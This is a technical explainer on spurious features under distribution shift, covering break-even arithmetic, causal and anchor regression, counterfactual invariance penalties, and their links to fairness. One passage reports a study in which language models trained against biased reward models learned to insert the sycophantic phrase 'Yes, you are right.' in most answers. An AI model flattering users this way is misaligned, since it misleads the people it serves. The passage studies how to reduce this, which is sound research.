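The stability test shows whether a feature's relation to the label may change, but not how far it will change or how much accuracy the model would lose without the feature. Removing a shortcut therefore makes sense only if the expected damage from such a change exceeds the value of the shortcut's information. Quite often the damage is smaller, and the shortcut is worth keeping.

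### The break-even point

In a made-up task, half the cases have Y = 1. The model has one stable signal from the core content, C, which indicates the right label 80% of the time. The suspect feature, Z, indicated the right label 90% of the time in training and will do so at some rate q in deployment. C and Z are independent given the label, and we can drop Z without harming C.

With a balanced label, C multiplies the odds of the label it indicates by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and Z multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If C and Z agree, the odds are 36 to 1. If they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the label Z indicates. The combined rule therefore always predicts Z's label, so its accuracy in deployment is q, the same as Z's. A model that uses only C is right 80% of the time, so removing Z improves accuracy if q is below 0.80. If Z's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, Z would be unstable, but keeping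 it would still add five percentage points of accuracy.

Log loss gives a different break-even point. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true label. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | How often | p |
|---|---|---|
| C and Z both right | 0.8q | 36/37 |
| Only Z right | 0.2q | 9/13 |
| Only C right | 0.8(1 − q) | 4/13 |
| Both wrong | 0.2(1 − q) | 1/37 |

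Weighting −ln p by how often each outcome occurs gives a loss of 1.665 − 1.570q. The model that uses only C has a loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500. The two losses are equal at q ≈ 0.74. When q is between 0.74 and 0.80, Z makes the predicted labels worse but the probabilities better. In that range, a clinic that treats everyone with a predicted probability above 50% should drop Z, but a clinic that passes the probability on to a doctor should keep it.

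The model might also have a second stable signal, also right 80% of the time and independent of the others given the label. When the two stable signals agree, they multiply the odds by 16, which outweighs Z's factor of 9. When they disagree, they cancel out and the prediction depends on Z. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and they disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so the accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32q. Without Z, the model has to guess when they disagree, which gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Z now improves accuracy as long as q is above 0.5, that is, until its correlation with the label reverses.

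| Z right in deployment | Accuracy, one core signal plus Z | Accuracy, two core signals plus Z | Log loss, one core signal plus Z | Log loss, two core signals plus Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 92.8% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 70% | 86.4% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 10% | 67.2% | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Z removed | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.37 |

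The break-even point for log loss stays at about 0.74 with the second signal. The core signals now usually prevent Z from changing the predicted label, but Z still moves the odds by a factor of nine in every case, which is too much once it has become less reliable.

Whether to remove Z depends on how its correlation will change, how well the model predicts without Z, and whether people will use the model's labels or its probabilities.

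### The worst-case guarantee for causes

The usual argument for keeping only the label's causes assumes much harsher shifts. Suppose Y = βC + ε, where C is the only cause and ε is independent noise with mean zero. A linear rule predicts bC + wZ. If someone sets C to c and Z to k, the expected squared error is

((β − b)c − wk)² + Var(ε)

If w is anything but zero, a large enough k makes this error as large as we like. The same goes for c if b differs from β. Only the causal rule, with b = β and w = 0, has an error that stays at Var(ε) under every intervention. It is therefore the *minimax* choice, the rule whose worst case is least bad:

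f_causal = argmin_f max_P E_P[(Y − f(C, Z))²]

Here P ranges over all interventions on the features, of any strength, that leave the label's mechanism unchanged. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Meinshausen with showing that, for linear models, no other rule achieves this. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, uses the connection to present causality as a risk minimisation problem.

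The guarantee holds only if every direct cause of the label is in the data. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) also points out that the causal rule is usually less accurate than ordinary regression on data like the training data, sometimes by a lot. For anti-causal tasks, the rule can be useless. If every input is an effect of the label, the set of causes is empty, and *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) calls the resulting predictor "vacuous".

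In the example with one core signal, the guarantee covers every value of q between 0 and 1. The rule that uses Z then has a worst-case accuracy of zero, so we should drop Z. If we know that q will stay above 0.80, we should keep Z by the same minimax reasoning.

### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Few real deployments set features to arbitrary values, so it is an empirical question whether the guarantee helps in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested it on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features by hand, after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, the sorting went like this:

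| Group | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | The causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them | Obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, current health insurance |

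They then tuned tree-based models, neural networks and specialised robustness methods on each group of features, about 42,000 models in all. They measured each model's accuracy in the original domain and a new one.

Models trained on all the features were the most accurate on every task in both domains, within statistical error. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common label. They also lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain in seven tasks, and lost less in only one, hospital mortality, where they again just predicted the more common label. Special-purpose methods such as invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

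Adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. This was surprising because, on their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant in the original domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

One possible explanation is that weak evidence changes a prediction only when combined with other evidence. Suppose 15% of people have a disease, so the prior odds are 0.18. A symptom that multiplies the odds by 3 raises them to 0.53, and a risk factor that multiplies them by 4 raises them to 0.71, so with either one alone the model still predicts "healthy". Together they raise the odds to 2.1, and the prediction flips. A feature that looks worthless alone can therefore still correct many borderline cases.

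Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain, even though the skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this, but it is a reminder that a cause can be unstable.

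A weakness of the study is that the causal groups are tiny. They contain 4 of the 25 features for diabetes and 5 of the 7,491 for each of the two tasks on intensive-care records, because Nastl and Hardt left out anything doubtful. The full feature set may have done better partly because it contains more information. Reddy and colleagues used the same groups on eight of the tasks. With XGBoost, a tree-based method, the average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% for the causal features, 76.7% for the arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all features, so nearly all of the gain came from features that may well be causes. With a neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set, at 73.8% against 73.3%. These results are good evidence for keeping doubtful features, but much weaker evidence for keeping features that are clearly not causes.

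### Why the full set won

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory. They conclude that its assumptions seldom hold for data like theirs. In their simulations, the causal features won only once the shift was strong, and the shifts between real domains may simply have been too mild. They also note that if the domains are reweightings of one another, the best predictor in one is the best in all of them. (Strictly, this requires weights that depend on the features alone, so that P(Y | X) stays the same.)

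Missing causes are another explanation. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider a label with one recorded cause C and one unrecorded cause U. What a model can learn from C alone in environment e is an average over U:

P_e(Y | C) = Σ_u P(Y | C, U = u) · P_e(U = u | C)

The first factor is the stable mechanism, but the second can differ between environments, as in the asbestos example. A non-causal feature that reflects U, called a *proxy*, can then provide some of the missing information about U.

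Their running example, in the notation used here, is

Y = C + U + ε_Y, and Z = U − C + ε_Z

where C, U and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A rule that uses only C predicts Y = C and has an expected squared error of 2, one unit from U and one from the noise. But Z + C equals U + ε_Z, which is a noisy measurement of U. Using half of it as an estimate of U brings the error down to 1.5.

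Whether Z helps then depends on the kind of shift. If the mean of U moves by δ, the error becomes 2 + δ² without Z and 1.5 + δ²/4 with it, so Z helps more as the shift grows. If Z picks up new noise with variance δ², the error stays at 2 without Z and rises to 1.5 + δ²/4 with it, so Z helps only while δ² is below 2. These figures assume training data without shifts. Zuo and Wang trained on a mixture of shifted environments and found the same pattern.

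Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounding more broadly and tried to measure it. Using mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable provides about another, they found every standard type of shift in all eight datasets. However, their figures for concept shift, around 2 for seven of the datasets, cannot be right, because a yes-or-no label can share at most one bit of information with anything. By the chain rule for mutual information, their other three estimates imply values between 0.02 and 0.42. Those values would still indicate some concept shift, but not that a hidden confounder caused it, because several mechanisms changing at once would look the same.

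### Do the benchmarks break the shortcuts?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had earlier found a similar result for images, with carefully done ordinary training matching the best specialised methods across seven datasets. In response, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such benchmarks cannot reveal the benefit of avoiding shortcuts, because their shifts do not make the shortcuts harmful.

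Their evidence is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which higher accuracy in the original domain goes with higher accuracy in the new one across many models. If the new domain broke a shortcut, models that relied on it more would do better in the original domain and worse in the new one, and the pattern would disappear. In the example with one core signal, the model that uses Z would be more accurate than the model that ignores it at a test site with q = 0.85, just as in the training data. The ranking would reverse at a site with q = 0.3, so only the second site is a test of reliance on Z.

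Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that researchers found the pattern in many of the image datasets they checked from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building better tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard test sets for subsets in which higher accuracy in the original domain predicts lower accuracy in the new one. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will find a few subsets by luck, but luck is a less convincing explanation for subsets that large.

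Discarding every benchmark on which ordinary training wins would be circular, because ordinary training would then lose on all the rest. The tasks that Nastl and Hardt used have real shifts between groups of people, and anyone deploying a model under similar shifts should accept their result. But the result doesn't provide an estimate of q for a deployment in which the correlation breaks, as it does for chest drains when a model screens patients on arrival.

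### Relying on a feature less

Developers can also keep an unstable feature and reduce its weight. Anchor regression does this according to the size of the expected shift. It needs an *anchor*, a recorded variable that affects the data and that nothing else in the graph affects, such as the hospital or the experimental batch. The anchor plays the role of the shift node D. The method splits the prediction error into the part that D predicts, meaning the differences in average error between environments, and the rest. It then minimises

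E[(rest)²] + γ · E[(part that D predicts)²]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes differences in the model's average error between environments more heavily.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which Z causes the label but also shares an unmeasured cause with it, like smoking when the records leave out occupation:

Z = D + U + ε_Z, and Y = Z + 2U + ε_Y

D is +1 in half of the training data and −1 in the other half, and the other terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of Z is 1. Ordinary regression gives 5/3, because a high Z also suggests a high U. Minimising the anchor objective by hand gives a coefficient of

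b = (γ + 4) / (γ + 2)

This is 5/3 at γ = 1, falls to 9/7 at γ = 5, and approaches the causal value as γ grows. If deployment then sets D to t, the expected squared error is

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

| Shift t | Ordinary (b = 1.67) | Anchor, γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | Causal (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
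| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

The causal rule has the same error everywhere, but it doesn't match ordinary regression until the shift is twice as large as any in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to a size set by γ. In this example the limit is √γ, or about 2.24 for γ = 5. A developer can therefore set γ by estimating how many times larger the variance of the deployment shift could be than the variance of the differences among the training environments.

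The protection covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training, and the theorem assumes linear relations. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends the idea to shifts that change the noise in the variables. As robustness goes to infinity, the method's coefficients are guaranteed to approach the causal ones only if the training shifts vary enough across the features and do not directly affect the label.

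Causal coefficients also predict poorly when the hidden cause shifts. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted U instead of Z, and the causal coefficient had a higher error than both ordinary and anchor regression at every shift strength. In the smoking example, this would be a site with more asbestos workers.

### Re-estimating what the feature means

A shortcut that has reversed still carries information, but the reversal is hard to detect. In the example with one core signal, if Z is right only 10% of the time in deployment, a model that predicted the opposite of Z would be right 90% of the time.

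A few labelled cases from the new site are often enough. With 100 of them, the standard error of an estimate of q is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% from 50% easily. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* proposes a training method that learns a representation from which developers can fit a predictor for a new site using only a few examples.

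*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to do it with no labels from the new site at all. The stable signal supplies rough labels, and the model learns from them what Z now means. Under three conditions, the errors in the rough labels can be corrected exactly:

- P(Y | C) is the same at the new site as in training;
- C and Z are independent given the label at that site;
- C still gives some information about the label there.

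For the example with one core signal, the correction takes one line. C and Z agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

and therefore q = (a − 0.2) / 0.6. In training, they agreed 74% of the time. If they agree only 26% of the time at the new site, q is 0.1. The model can then add the new log-odds from Z to the old log-odds from C and subtract the log-odds of the base rate, which are zero here.

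A simulation in the same paper closely resembles this example. The stable signal was correct 75% of the time, while the unstable one was correct 95% and 70% of the time in two training environments and 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test, a method that used only the stable signal scored 74.9%, and the adapted model scored 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added between two and three percentage points in each style. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

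The independence condition is the main concern. Suppose Z is right only 50% of the time at the new site, but is wrong whenever C is wrong, perhaps because both depend on image quality. They would then agree in 70% of cases, the formula would put q at 83%, and the model would keep using a worthless feature. The method still scored 88.6% in a second simulation that violated this condition, although nobody has worked out which weaker condition would be enough. The estimate also becomes less reliable when the stable signal is weak. If C were right only 55% of the time, the formula would divide by 0.1 instead of 0.6, and small errors in the agreement rate would become large errors in q.

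Zuo and Wang's more modest method keeps the coefficients fixed and uses unlabelled data from the new site only to decide which features to include. It learns from many training environments which statistics, such as the variance of Z or its correlation with C, are associated with an unreliable proxy. It improved on fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, though only slightly for predicting income from census data. It needs some training environments in which the proxy failed.

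Without labels, no method can tell certain shifts apart. In Zuo and Wang's running example, raising the mean of U by δ and raising the mean of Z directly by δ produce exactly the same distribution of C and Z. The proxy helps in the first case however large δ is, but in the second it does harm once δ² exceeds 2. Deciding whether to use the proxy therefore requires knowing what changed.

Adapting the model may also be impossible because of privacy rules or the computation required, as Butler and colleagues mention. They recommend working out how well the stable features alone would do, as a floor for performance in deployment.

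### Choosing between average and worst-case performance

In the break-even example, accuracy and log loss both change linearly with q, so average performance over many sites depends only on the average q, weighted by the number of cases at each site. Keeping Z maximises average performance if the expected average of q is above the break-even rate for the chosen measure. It maximises worst-case performance only if the lowest plausible q is above that rate.

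Suppose a company plans to deploy a model at ten equally busy clinics. Z will be right 90% of the time at nine of them and 10% of the time at the other, so the average q is 82%. With one core signal, keeping Z raises average accuracy from 80% to 82%, but the model is wrong nine times out of ten at the worst clinic. With two core signals, keeping Z raises average accuracy to 90%, and accuracy at the worst clinic is 67%. Keeping Z looks terrible for a medical model in the first case but is at least arguable in the second, where a developer could improve the result by giving Z less weight.

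Average performance is a reasonable goal if mistakes do little harm and are spread over many sites, and if someone will notice when the model fails at one site. Worst-case performance should be the goal if a failure at one site would do serious harm before anyone noticed. It should also be the goal if people or other models can exploit the shortcut, as with answer length in reward models, because q then tends to drift towards its worst value.

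If nobody can say how low q might go, it is safer to start with the stable features alone and add Z at each site once there is evidence that it helps there. If there is only one core signal and the conditions for re-estimation hold, the rate at which C and Z agree provides that evidence before any labels arrive, because Z improves accuracy only at sites where they agree in more than 68% of cases.

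## Requiring predictions to stay the same when the feature changes

Once a developer has decided to give up a shortcut, "don't use the ink" is still too vague an instruction to train a model on. Veitch and colleagues make it precise by comparing the input that a case produced with the input it would have produced had the suspect feature been different. Write X(z) for the input we would have seen if someone had set Z to z and left everything else alone. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output for every such version of a case:

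f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The ink experiment created such pairs physically, and an invariant classifier would have given both photographs of a lesion the same score. People test language models in a similar way by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checking that the predicted sentiment stays the same.

The second half of the pair usually can't be observed. For example, nobody knows how a review of a comedy would have read if the film had been a horror film. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive the properties an invariant predictor must have in ordinary data, where each case has only one value of Z.

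### Three parts of the input

They divide the input according to its causal links:

- the core content, C, has a causal link to the label, and Z does not affect it;
- the background, B, is affected by Z but has no causal link to the label;
- the entangled part, E, has causal links to both.

These parts need not be particular words or pixels, and nobody has to locate them. If the task is to predict "helpful" votes from a product review, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment, the product's topic might belong to the core content. Length might belong to the entangled part, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. If the task is to predict a film's rating from a review, and Z is the genre, an actor's name is entangled when he tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other kinds.

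The two graphs differ only in the arrows that touch Y:

Causal-direction: C → Y ← E ← Z → B

Anti-causal: C ← Y → E ← Z → B

In both, Y and Z may also correlate because of an unmeasured common cause (Y ← U → Z), selection (Y → S ← Z), or both. An ordinary model uses the background because it reveals Z, which predicts Y.

An invariant predictor can depend only on C. Any independence the graph implies between C and Z must therefore also hold between f(X) and Z, which we can check in ordinary data.

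### Reading the conditions off the graphs

In an anti-causal task, C connects to the rest of the graph only through the arrow from Y. Every path from C to Z therefore leaves through Y, and Y is never a collider on it. Conditioning on Y blocks all of these paths, so

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Among films with the same rating, an invariant predictor gives comedies and horror films the same distribution of scores. The overall distributions can still differ. If the comedies in the data have better ratings, an accurate predictor should give them higher scores.

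In a causal-direction task, the arrow runs from C into Y. If Y and Z share an unmeasured cause, Y is a collider on the path C → Y ← U → Z, and also on C → Y ← E ← Z. Both paths are blocked as long as we do not condition on Y, so

f(X) ⊥ Z

Selection changes this because the data contain only cases with S = 1, which opens the path C → Y → S ← Z. Conditioning on Y blocks that path but opens C → Y ← E ← Z. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y therefore follows only if the association is purely spurious, so that the entangled part contains no information about the label.

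| Task | Source of the non-causal correlation | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Causal-direction | Confounding | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal-direction | Selection, with a purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Causal-direction | Confounding and selection together | Neither condition follows |

A training penalty can push a model towards independence overall (the *marginal penalty*) or independence within each value of Y (the *conditional penalty*).

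Both graphs assume that C and Z are connected only through Y. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation, and it fails for surgical ink. Doctors mark the lesions that look suspicious, so even among melanomas, the marked ones look worse than the unmarked ones. A classifier that relied only on the skin would rightly give the marked melanomas higher scores, but the conditional penalty would penalize it for doing so.

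*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general rule that can handle such cases. If a set of variables W contains no effects of Z and blocks every non-causal path between Z and the prediction, then an invariant predictor's output is independent of Z given W, written f(X) ⊥ Z | W. In the ink example, W could be a suspicion score that doctors record before deciding what to mark, provided the decision depends on nothing else about the lesion.

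### What the wrong condition costs

Suppose that in an anti-causal task, Y and Z are both balanced and agree 90% of the time. A perfect classifier always outputs Y. It satisfies conditional independence, because its output cannot vary with Z once Y is fixed, but it violates marginal independence, because it outputs 1 for 90% of the cases with Z = 1 and 10% of those with Z = 0.

Now suppose a developer imposes the marginal condition anyway, on a predictor that depends only on Y. Let a be the chance that it outputs 1 when Y = 1, and b the chance when Y = 0. Independence from Z requires

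0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b

which is true only if a = b. The predictor then outputs 1 equally often whatever the label, so it is a coin toss.

A predictor that also uses Z can do slightly better. Let r be the share of cases for which it outputs 1, which must be the same for both values of Z. Where Z = 1, 90% of the labels are 1, so the error rate is at least |0.9 − r|, even if the predictor has access to every label. Where Z = 0, the error rate is at least |r − 0.1|. The two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so the average error is at least 40% and accuracy is at most 60%.

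To reach that 60% with r = 0.5, the predictor must output 0 for 40 of every 90 cases in which Y and Z are both 1, and output 1 for 40 of every 90 in which both are 0. It has to treat cases with the same label differently depending on Z, which the penalty was supposed to stop.

The opposite mistake, using the conditional penalty in a causal-direction task, can do just as much harm. Suppose C and U are independent fair coins and Z always equals U. Let Y be 1 with probability 90% if C and U are both 1, 50% if only one of them is, and 10% if neither is. Predicting Y from C alone is right 70% of the time and satisfies the marginal condition. But among cases with Y = 1, C is 1 in 64% of those with Z = 1 and in 83% of those with Z = 0, because a positive label is more likely to be due to C when U is 0. The conditional penalty treats this difference as bias. A function of C can remove it only by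 ignoring C, which reduces accuracy to 50%.

### Passing the test without being invariant

The conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for half of the comedy reviews and half of the horror reviews. Its output is independent of genre, but changing the genre of every review could still change every prediction.

Fawkes and Evans consider the case where the output and Z are both binary. For each example, the output can respond to Z in only four ways: it is always 0, it is always 1, it copies Z, or it reverses Z. If half the examples copy Z and half reverse it, the output is 1 half the time at either value of Z, yet changing Z flips every prediction. The data would look the same if half the outputs were always 0 and half always 1. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions alone place no lower limit on the share of predictions that would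 stay the same. However, the base rate limits how many can change. If only 10% of outputs are 1 at each value of Z, changing Z can flip at most 20% of predictions.

Veitch and colleagues mention that a dependence can also go undetected if some values of Z never occur in the training data, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and X.

A second, more discouraging result from Fawkes and Evans is that in almost all discrete causal models, every invariant predictor uses only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant predictor is a constant. Real data can be an exception, because "almost all" refers to the space of possible models. For example, if someone appends a tag to the word "the" in every review, the tag changes the text, but a function that strips out the tags is invariant. The result is a bigger problem when Z is an attribute like race, which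 many people argue affects nearly everything in a person's record.

For accuracy in deployment, the conditional condition may be enough without full invariance. Consider an anti-causal task in which only the relation between Y and Z shifts, while P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z) stay fixed. In the new environment,

P_new(f(X) | Y) = Σ_z P(f(X) | Y, Z = z) · P_new(Z = z | Y)

If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the first factor is the same for every z, so the sum equals P(f(X) | Y), as in training. The predictor is therefore *risk-invariant*, meaning its expected loss is the same throughout the shift family. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) also reports an approximate converse, in which algorithms that find accurate risk-invariant predictors come close to satisfying the condition.

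Kavak and colleagues also guarantee less than invariance. They show that only the stable path from label to prediction remains active, but this result concerns average effects, so an individual prediction might still change with Z. The guarantee also requires the data to include every relevant confounder and to have some overlap. If every waterbird appears against water, no penalty can separate the bird from the background.

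The gap between the conditions and true invariance therefore matters most when each case has to get the same treatment regardless of Z, and less when the aim is to keep accuracy steady.

### When the best invariant predictor carries over

Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance helps under a specific shift family. The causal graph and the overall frequency of the label stay fixed, while the distribution of the unmeasured cause U or the selection rule may change. Books might be rare in the training reviews but common in deployment, for example, or the training data might cover only popular films. Within this family, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training is also the best invariant predictor in deployment if any of these holds:

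- the task is anti-causal;
- the task is causal-direction, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
- the task is causal-direction, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and Y is the sum of an effect of C, an effect of U and noise.

For anti-causal tasks, the argument takes one line. The best prediction from C depends on P(C | Y) and P(Y), and neither changes. (If P(Y) does change, the prior-odds adjustment described earlier can correct for it.)

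The additivity requirement excludes cases in which U changes how C relates to the label. Suppose detail makes book reviews more helpful but clothing reviews less helpful. If the training data are mostly book reviews and the deployment data mostly clothing reviews, the relation between detail and helpfulness reverses. A predictor that learned to rate detailed reviews as more helpful will then fail, even if it is invariant to sentiment.

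This guarantee requires data from only one environment, provided Z or a good proxy for it is recorded, whereas methods that search for relations that hold everywhere need several. But the guarantee compares the predictor only with other invariant predictors, so a predictor that uses Z might still be better.

Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant predictor is also the minimax choice if, in addition, the association is purely spurious and Z never completely determines the label Y. Any predictor that gains from the correlation between Y and Z in one environment then loses in another where the correlation reverses. Like the earlier guarantee for causal predictors, this result matters only if such a reversal could realistically happen.

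When the entangled part is informative, invariance can reduce accuracy in every environment. For example, a lesion might light up on a scan only if the patient has the disease (Y = 1) and has received a contrast dye (Z = 1). A bright lesion would then prove that the patient is ill, at any hospital. But without the dye the same lesion would have stayed dark, so an invariant predictor cannot use the brightness. If the scan shows nothing else, the predictor must give every patient the same score.

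Suppose half the patients are ill. A rule that diagnoses the disease whenever the lesion lights up is wrong only for ill patients who did not get the dye. It is right 95% of the time if disease and dye agree in 90% of cases, and 55% of the time if they agree in only 10%. The constant prediction is right 50% of the time either way. Negation words pose a similar problem in language tasks. The developer therefore needs to determine whether the entangled part is informative before requiring invariance.

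### The original experiments

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested the theory with BERT, an early language model, mostly on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They trained versions of the model with each penalty at various strengths.

In the first experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", chosen by a coin flip Z. The label Y was whether the review gave four or five stars, and they resampled the data so that Y and Z agreed in only 30% of cases. Swapping the suffixes produced true counterfactual pairs. With the conditional penalty, which matches this anti-causal task, as few as 1.4% of predicted labels flipped after the swap. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties severely reduced accuracy, as the earlier arithmetic would lead us to expect. At 30% agreement, no predictor independent of Z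 can exceed 80% accuracy, and such a predictor is right only half the time if its output depends only on Y.

The second experiment used a natural feature, the reviewer's sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. The causal-direction task was to predict whether a review got many helpful votes, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The researchers again set the agreement between Y and Z to 30% in training, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, but the marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive.

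They also varied the agreement between Y and Z in the test data. The unpenalised models lost accuracy quickly as the agreement rose, and in the helpfulness task the model did worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with the matching penalty kept their accuracy best across environments, but the penalty somewhat lowered their accuracy on data like the training data.

The third experiment used MNLI, the inference dataset in which negation words often accompany contradictions. The researchers treated the task as anti-causal because annotators wrote each sentence to fit an assigned label. They grouped examples by label and by whether negation was present, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy a lot and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy. When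 the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label, so its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

These results fit the theory well, but the researchers controlled the shifts. In the helpfulness task, they created the correlation by requiring a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews, so it came from sentiment's direct effect on the label rather than from a hidden common cause. The marginal condition is still the right one because Y remains a collider, but the test provides little evidence about how well the method handles the messier confounding in real reviews.

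### Later tests

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, repeated the helpfulness task with artificial suffixes. With a medium or strong marginal penalty, accuracy became nearly constant across test environments, as the theory predicts. They also found that balancing the training data first, so that Y and Z no longer correlate, breaks the marginal condition in causal-direction tasks. In the coin example above, C equals 1 in 50% of cases at either value of Z before balancing, but afterward it equals 1 in 40% of cases with Z = 1 and 60% of cases with Z = 0. The marginal penalty then discourages the model from using the core content.

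In an anti-causal task on handwritten digits, they found that the method can fail when there is a second shortcut. The label was whether the digit was small or large, Z was the colour of noise at the top of the image, and the second shortcut was the position of a green cross, which also correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy stayed at chance with the conditional penalty for colour, probably because the model relied on the cross instead.

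Their test on photographs of celebrities shows why a model shouldn't be judged by the condition alone. The label was blond hair, and Z was perceived gender. The conditional penalty cut the gap in error rates between the genders from 0.243 to 0.001, so the model almost fully satisfied the condition. But average worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to 15%, although it varied a lot between runs. A model can meet the condition by being equally bad at recognising one of the labels in both genders. Schrouff and colleagues suspect there is another, unrecorded confounder.

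Wang and colleagues applied both penalties to reward models and found that the conditional penalty reduced sycophancy more, which at first seems to contradict the theory. People's preferences are an effect of the answers they read, so the graph in the paper implies the marginal condition. To test for sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. They trained language models against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers per prompt. With an ordinary reward model, for 93% of the test prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase. The marginal penalty reduced this to 63%, and the conditional penalty to 20%.

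The way the data were constructed probably explains this. The researchers placed the phrase (Z) according to which answer was preferred (Y), so the graph for this experiment is C → Y → Z. Conditioning on Y blocks the path from content (C) to phrase, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches this graph. The theory is therefore correct here if we draw the graph from how the data were constructed rather than from the general description of the task.

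Their other results are harder to explain. In three sets of reviews, they tied positive sentiment to a topic, such as food in restaurant reviews. The conditional penalty left less bias than the marginal one for eight of the nine topics they measured. But for film reviews that mention music, the conditional penalty cut accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88%. On a test of demographic discrimination, the marginal penalty did better overall.

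Whether a penalty is worth using also depends on the strength of the correlation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several correction methods on test data in which the training correlation was inverted. On modified handwritten digits, no method helped substantially until the shortcut was paired with the label in more than 85% of the training data. On chest X-rays, several methods already helped at rates between 70% and 85%. A penalty may therefore bring little benefit when the training correlation is moderate, even if the shift is severe.

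### The connection to fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The two observable conditions are also established fairness criteria. *Demographic parity*, f(X) ⊥ Z, requires equal rates of positive predictions in each group. *Equalised odds*, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, requires equal error rates in each group for people with the same label. The two criteria usually conflict, and people have long argued about which to use. The causal account makes the choice depend partly on how the data arose.

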